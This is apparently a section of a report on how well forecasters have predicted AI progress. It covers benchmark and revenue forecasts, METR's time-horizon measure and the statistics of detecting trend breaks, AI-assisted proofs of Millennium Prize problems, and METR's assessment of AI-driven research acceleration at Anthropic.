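The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the most accurate quarter of participants included both people who were very worried about AI and people who were not.

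### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, an AI Digest survey asked people what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 respondents. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

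| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
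| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by seven points and the no-change forecast by nine. The no-change forecast was closer on public concern, where it was off by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was 1.4 points too high.

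Their revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the $4.7 billion figure was out of date. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even a forecaster who started from $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, a high but plausible rate, would have forecast $19.2 billion, more than a third below the actual total.

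The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own models' risk ratings. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that rating rose too. Many had doubted that a model could give much useful help to someone with only basic training. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

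The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but that is little evidence that human-level machine intelligence is on track for 2030, their median date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes that inference as a naive reading. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of good benchmark forecasts can't show which group is right about the longer run.

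The same groups opened a survey for 2026 last January, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its results will come after the year ends, but other forecasts for 2026 can already be compared with events. The most closely watched are about a measure called the time horizon.

### What the time horizon measures

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

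METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers get such a number. They pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. The researchers fit a curve that links its chance of success to the human time, which can be written as

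chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is always shorter than the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, a system with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% time horizon of three hours, because 1/(1 + 3/12) = 0.8. Two forecasts of "the time horizon" can therefore differ severalfold for the same system if one uses the 50% threshold and the other uses the 80% threshold.

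The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a system can do two hours of anyone's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results. A new hire could start on one without knowing the company or its code.

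### Forecasts for 2026

The largest regular survey of opinion on AI progress is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions.

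The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which a panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

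The experts' forecast roughly continued the long-run trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. Cotra, whose forecast appears below, put the average for 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which is nearly the same pace.

The panel had already been too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out under the post that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score based on so few problems is noisy, but it is the score the panel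 was asked to forecast.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, describes a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). On 14 January, she forecast the 50% time horizon that the best AI model would reach by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

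In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra did not take the number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks in METR's collection at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that models would fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

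Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November, after adding much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

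If a working week is 40 hours and the figure refers to 50% success, the time horizon has doubled about three times since Cotra's January forecast, compared with fewer than two on the old trend. The outcome is close to her 80th percentile, which she had thought unlikely but possible. Her revised guess of over 100 hours is so far too high. She had to decide how much of one jump to project forward, like the forecasters who revise upwards after any surprise, and one noisy measurement was a poor basis for that.

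The panel's forecast looks worse. METR says that the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar. If the 80% time horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it is now above ten hours, three times what the experts expected. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030.

The measurements used in these comparisons could be off by more than the forecasts were. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. If those times are all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, which contains Cotra's January median and comes close to her March guess. The doubling time changed by less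 than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a forecast of the growth rate is easier to grade than a forecast of the level.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in time horizons in the years when models crossed that range came from measuring tasks in human time.

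The measure also leaves out work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Millennium Prize problems

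In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture. That summer the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the other six or substantially help to do so. The median expert gave 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

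A crude base rate gives almost the same number. One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year, which implies a 20% chance (1 − 0.96^5.5) of at least one more in the five and a half years to the end of 2030, and a 47% chance by the end of 2040. The match for 2030 may be a coincidence, but a forecaster could have reached 20% without believing that AI would change how quickly such problems are solved.

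Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the institute's article, rejected that base rate because mathematicians had worked on the problems for about a century on average before the prizes existed. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. This remark influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else, and he had to judge whether it was a serious estimate or an advertisement.

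Hassabis's timing was about right, though a competitor got there first. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that its mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps describe how prime numbers are distributed (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which confirmed it the next day.

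At the old rate of 4% a year, two solutions in the same year would happen about once in 1,200 years. The better explanation is that solving such a problem no longer depended only on how many gifted people worked on it, which makes the panel's question a regime-break question.

Some forecasters did update after September. Williams reports that superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Even spread over four months, that is about 27% a year, nearly seven times the old rate. Events with a 10% probability are not rare, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that the figure was wrong. Longer-range expectations were further off. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*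 (2024) asked when an AI system would independently solve one of the problems and have the work published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

Forecasters who were surprised may still score well under the rules for settling the panel's question. The panel counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, and he will almost certainly be right even though AI solved two problems in 2026. The 2030 question could go either way, since the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The panel's 20% was therefore partly a forecast of when the institute would recognise a solution.

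If AI only assisted, another condition is that five specialists must agree that its part of the solution "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, the specialists might disagree about whether AI was necessary to prove the hypothesis.

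### A dispute over what the panel was asked

Some of the panel's most quoted figures come from a question with no official outcome. The question described three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), of which the rapid one was closest to the predictions of AI company leaders. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answers as probabilities, giving a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

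Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who sees a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and who otherwise expects no one to, has an expected share of 23%. A second panelist who is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would give the same answer, but only the first thinks a transformation is possible. If the first panelist had given the share she thought most likely instead of the average, she would have said zero.

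A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the launch post, argued that nobody could derive probabilities from what the panelists had been asked. The institute then changed its wording, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is more accurate but much less useful to a reader who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

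A second complaint was that the "slow" scenario was not slow. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that the "best matching" wording meant the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Yet within months of the survey, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tidier tasks, so at least one part of the slow scenario for 2030 was close to coming true by February 2026.

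### Which kinds of question went well

| Kind of question | Who forecast it | How they did | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely disasters that did not happen | XPT | Well, but so did simple rules | Any error was towards too much change |
| Cost and scale of green technology | XPT | Badly | Too much progress |
| AI benchmarks, about three years ahead | XPT | Badly, and superforecasters worst | Too little progress |
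| AI benchmarks, one year ahead | AI Digest | Well, except on Cybench | Mostly too little progress |
| Hard programming problems | LEAP | Badly | Too little progress |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP and Cotra | LEAP badly, Cotra within her range | Too short |
| Revenue of AI companies | AI Digest | Badly | Too low by about half |
| Public concern about technology | AI Digest | Badly | Too high by about three times |
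| OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks | AI Digest | Two of three on the right side of 50% | Too low on chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
| Landmark results in mathematics | XPT and LEAP | Badly, though LEAP's question is still open | Too late |

The AI Digest respondents did better on benchmarks than the XPT participants partly because they looked one year ahead instead of three. The two groups also differed. People who follow an AI newsletter and expect human-level machines by 2030 will tend to forecast well in a year of fast progress and badly if progress stalls. The AI Digest respondents' error on public concern fits this, since enthusiasts for a technology may assume that everyone else is paying attention too.

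Scoring is also lopsided for questions that ask when something will happen, because a forecast that was too late is proved wrong the day AI reaches the milestone, while one that was too early isn't proved wrong until its date passes. The panel's median expert expects AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and nobody can show that to be too early until 2050. Questions with a fixed date, such as next December's benchmark scores, avoid this problem because errors in either direction show up on the same day. On those questions, too, forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low than too high.

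## When a trend in AI progress changes, how soon can anyone tell?

Forecasts of AI capability come out too low partly because forecasters keep extending a trend for months after it has changed. Individual models scatter around any trend, so the first few models after a change look much like earlier models that happened to score above the trend. For METR's time horizon, the difference takes most of a year to show.

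### One line or two

A test for a structural break compares the fit of one straight line with the fit of two lines that meet. The analyst first counts time horizons in doublings, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. For each fit, she then adds up the squared distances between the AI models and the line to get the total misfit.

Two lines almost always fit better than one, even when nothing has changed, because the joint lets them bend towards random scatter. The test therefore asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A common measure is

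F = (misfit of one line − misfit of two lines) / (misfit of two lines / (n − 3)),

where n is the number of models and 3 is the number of quantities the two-line fit has to estimate (a starting level, a slope and a change in slope).

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and a new record-setting model appears every two months. Suppose also that single models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a typical model is off by a factor of about 1.4. With a year of models on each side of the joint, 13 in all, the misfit would typically be about 3.28 for one line and 2.50 for two. That gives an F of 0.78/0.25, or 3.1. The usual cut-off is 5.0, which chance alone exceeds in one test out of 20, so the analyst could not claim a break even though progress had sped up by 75%.

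| Record on each side of the joint | Models | Typical F | F needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 18 months | 19 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| 24 months | 25 | 16.0 | 4.3 |

The last column assumes that the analyst knows when the trend changed. If she tries every date and keeps the best one, she is much more likely to find an apparent change by chance, and the standard correction raises the threshold to roughly 9. The 18-month record then fails the test as well.

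### Nine months for a single model

The wait is shorter if a long record has already established the old trend. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, progress speeds up from 0.143 to 0.25 doublings a month, so the new trend pulls ahead of the old one by 0.107 doublings a month. A model stands out when it is two standard deviations above the old trend, which here means one doubling, and the new trend takes a little over nine months to get that far ahead.

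Even then, only about half of new models would clear the bar, since half of them fall below the new trend. An analyst would have to wait about 13 months for a given model to have an 80% chance of revealing the change. Combining evidence from several models shortens the wait. The expected signal passes two standard deviations after about eight months if a new model comes out every two months, and after six months if one comes out every month.

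A lower bar would lead to more false alarms, which are already common at two standard deviations. If ten models come out in a year and the trend hasn't changed, there is a 21% chance that at least one is that far above it.

Waiting also leads to errors. After a year, the new trend is 1.29 doublings above the old one, so a forecaster still using the old trend will forecast too low by a factor of 2.4. After two years, the factor is almost six.

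The scatter of half a doubling is an assumption, and the real scatter may be larger. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, put Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.95 times the long-run trend and calculated that this was 1.43 standard deviations above it. That implies a scatter of about two-thirds of a doubling, which would lengthen the nine months to more than twelve.

### What METR reported, and when

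In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted tentatively that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the faster rate was based on only about six models.

In early 2026 METR published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was now about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those released in 2025 alone, so the estimate depended on the start date the analyst chose. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

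The most likely cause of the speed-up is reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. METR had a hint of the speed-up about six months after that release and a firm estimate after roughly sixteen, so the real delay was longer than the nine months in the example.

The faster trend has since held up well. Starting from o3's 110 minutes at its release in April 2025, 19 months of growth at the old rate gives 12 hours, while doubling every four months gives 49. The best models are now at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is much closer to the second figure.

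It is too early to say whether the change in doubling time from four months to 3.6 is a further acceleration. The two trends differ by only 0.028 doublings a month, so it would take three years for a single model's result to stand out. The difference is also about as large as the variation ErnestScribbler found between different ways of analysing the same data.

### Why long tasks blur the picture

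The scatter also depends on the tasks METR uses. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

On METR's curve with β set to 1, a model with a 16-hour time horizon should complete 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should complete 80%. On a test with ten eight-hour tasks, their expected scores differ by little more than one success. Luck on a single task can therefore move the estimate by a doubling, which is as large as the signal in the nine-month example.

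In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Paying several professionals to attempt a task gets expensive when each attempt takes a week, and METR says it relies on experts' estimates for some tasks instead. ErnestScribbler points to a possible bias that outsiders can't check. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time could differ from the published one.

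A new set of tasks can also cause some or all of a break in the trend. Fithian's finding about the human time scale raises a similar worry, because models gained time horizon easily as they moved from two-minute to 30-minute tasks. That can't explain the growth since o3, because o3 had already passed that range.

Measurement adds further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often longer, and it does not evaluate every model. At one point, its list of notable models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

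### Checking the break on other measures

If METR's tasks produced the speed-up, it should not appear in measures built from other tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at METR's time horizon and three other measures: an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

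Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with a joint, and curves that steepen over time. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated this. Mueller and Rauh ran a similar out-of-sample test on conflicts. The test guards against favouring a jointed line just because it is more flexible, since a curve fitted to noise will predict the next models badly.

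On three of the four measures, a single line did clearly worse than the best alternative, which used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. That alternative had a one-time jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Splitting the models by type also avoids most of the search for a break date, because the analyst has a reason to expect a break before she looks at the scores. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

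WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have not trained for that setting. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break. The three measures that did show acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them directly. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

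A straight line can seem to fit a trend well even when the trend's slope has changed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and described the best models' scores as rising linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A few months later, Epoch AI used a version of the same index and found that two lines predicted better than one.

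A total can also grow faster each year while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate rises towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share increases. If a company with $9 billion in revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and one with $1 billion grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster would have to look at each company separately to see that neither trend had changed.

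### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used the same data to forecast a slowdown. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, then flattens towards a ceiling. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past.

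They explain the curve with a model in which a system's ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning. Each follows its own S-shaped curve. When one flattens, the other can keep ability rising, so overall progress looks exponential until the last curve flattens too. On this view, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs.

The S-shaped curve missed the measured time horizons by about five minutes on average, against 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-shaped curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested theirs on the data used to build it. They say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth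 are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

The paper's simplest curve failed quickly. It is S-shaped, with a ceiling at twice its value at the inflection point. METR's results for mid-2025 were around two hours, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours in a result METR published in December 2025, two months before the paper came out, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

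METR's November update shows no slowdown, but the two-technology version is harder to dismiss because it puts the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, less than six months before the update.

The wider point survives, because a levelling-off is as hard to see early as an acceleration. METR makes a related argument against fitting S-shaped curves at all: the early part of one looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The size of the problem follows from the formula for the curve. If r is its early growth rate and t is the time since the inflection point (negative before it), an exponential fitted to the early part is too high by a factor of

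1 + e^(rt).

Three doubling times before the inflection point, the exponential is 12.5% too high, or 0.17 doublings. One doubling time before, it is 50% too high, or 0.58 doublings. The error reaches a full doubling, which is two standard deviations in the example, only at the inflection point. By the time one model clearly shows that growth is flattening, the time horizon is halfway to its ceiling.

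### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders see only the models that companies release. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, using data on unreleased models and about 15 interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

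The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a description of the method, says that this version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two lines that meet at a point and divides the slope of the second by the slope of the first.

METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so this would be a second speed-up.

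The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of method. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would support the smaller figure, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would support the larger one. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

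METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than about 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

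Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

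### A jump or a steeper slope?

The published scores are also consistent with Anthropic's progress having jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Anthropic calculated that its scores had risen by 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress, while the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

A jump like that can look like a change of slope if the analyst forces her two trend lines to meet. Suppose progress jumps ahead by five months' worth and then continues at the old rate for a year, with one new model a month. The second line must start where the first ends, so it climbs steeply to reach the new models, and its slope comes out about 1.6 times the old one. The analyst would report a 60% acceleration even though the pace had not changed.

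The two explanations give very different forecasts. If progress made a single jump, the old trend stays about five months behind, but if the slope became steeper, the gap grows every month.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that this account fails once unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart with the help of an AI model and concluded that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. This is a forum commenter's reading of a chart, but it is compatible with METR's range and suggests that the 1.9 may combine a jump with a smaller change in slope.

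Access to internal data shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its 15 July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with the company's data, METR could not say this until almost four months after 15 July. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

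Faster progress on benchmarks may also correspond to smaller gains in practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, so we would expect the projections to be longer than the internal figures. The slower growth is stronger evidence against reading the time-horizon trend as a forecast of useful work, though it covers only a few months, which is short compared with the nine-month example.

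### How often do technologies jump?

A forecaster who can't yet tell from the data whether a trend has broken can start from the base rate of such breaks. The best-known attempt to estimate one is by AI Impacts, which searched the history of 37 technological trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events moved a trend forward by more than a century at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time needed to send a message across the ocean, and the atomic bomb, which multiplied the energy in a given weight of explosive.

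About a third of the trends contained at least one century-sized jump, but many of the records run for centuries, so the average rate was only about one such jump per thousand years of a trend's history. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of a century-sized jump in any given decade.

AI Impacts chose its trends partly by looking for cases where someone already suspected a jump, so it treats the one-third share as an upper limit for technology in general. The choice of measure creates a similar problem, because people may take an interest in a quantity only after something has changed it dramatically. Old records are also sparse, so a steady improvement can look like a leap if a century passes between two surviving measurements.

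The larger difficulty for AI is the unit, years of progress. At a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, so a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon more than 100,000-fold at once. The jump at Mythos Preview was worth about five months. AI can therefore change greatly within two years without any jump that comes near AI Impacts' list. The count also leaves out changes of slope, such as the fall in the doubling time from seven months to about four, so it gives no base rate for the kind of break that is clearest in METR's record.

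## Which AI questions are routine, and which are regime breaks?

A change in the trend of AI progress can take most of a year to show up in the data. Forecasters who can't wait that long have to judge beforehand how far to trust the past record, and research on political instability suggests five things to check. No single source proposes all five, so the list is this report's own synthesis of the evidence on wars, revolutions and forecasting tournaments.

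1. Does the quantity have a long record that predicts its next value? Deaths in an existing war do.
2. Are there many past cases of the event? Collapses of central authority were too rare for the State Failure Task Force to analyse on their own.
3. Have the causes stayed the same? The task force's 2010 model lost most of its accuracy after 2004.
4. Does the outcome turn on thresholds and on what people conceal? In Kuran's theory, one person's hidden threshold can separate a revolution from a tiny demonstration.
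5. Does the outcome feed back on its own causes? Each new protester makes it safer for the next one to join.

A purely routine question would get the answers yes, yes, yes, no and no. Most questions match this pattern only in part, and some answers matter more than others.

A smooth record can mislead badly if it is short. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates what would follow if the jump at Claude Mythos Preview had started a new trend, with time horizons doubling every month. From an estimated 87 hours, seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would give 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay called this unlikely. By November the best models could finish tasks about a working week long, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 280, partly because the starting estimate was also too high.

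Feedback loops can make forecasting easier if they have run long enough to show up in past data. War makes further war more likely, and because this has been happening for years in the countries concerned, continued war there is easy to predict. Loops cause trouble for forecasters when they are new or were too weak to affect past data. AI companies have for years used the money one model attracts to train the next, so trends in spending and scores already reflect that loop, but they barely reflect AI systems doing AI research.

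The table applies the five tests to eight questions about AI.

| Question | Long record? | Many past cases? | Same causes? | Thresholds or concealment? | Feedback? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores a year from now | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Little | Some | Routine |
| Spending on data centres | Yes | Few busts | Until 2027, probably | Investors' confidence | Yes, mostly old | Mixed |
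| Use of AI at work next year | Short | Yes, for older technologies | Mostly | Little | Mild | Routine |
| First large AI-caused disaster | No | None | No | Yes | Possibly | Regime break |
| Binding US licensing law | No | Few | Depends on events | Some, but votes are public | Some | Mixed |
| International agreement to slow AI | No | Few | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Regime break |
| Surge of public alarm | Only for the usual level | Very few | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
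| AI research that speeds itself up | Less than a year | None | No | Yes | Yes, and new | Regime break |

### Benchmarks, spending and use at work

Forecasters did well on most benchmarks one year ahead in 2025, and the tests suggest they can again if they account for the 100% ceiling on scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the best score rose from about 8% to 37% between the first results and early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A forecaster who adds another 29 points at each step gets 66%, 95% and then an impossible 124%. Extrapolating the odds of a right answer works better. The odds rose 6.8-fold, and multiplying them by 6.8 at each step gives scores of 80% and then 96%.

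Forecasting five years ahead is a different kind of question, because leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Most of the tests that will matter in 2031 don't exist yet, so there are no past scores to extrapolate from.

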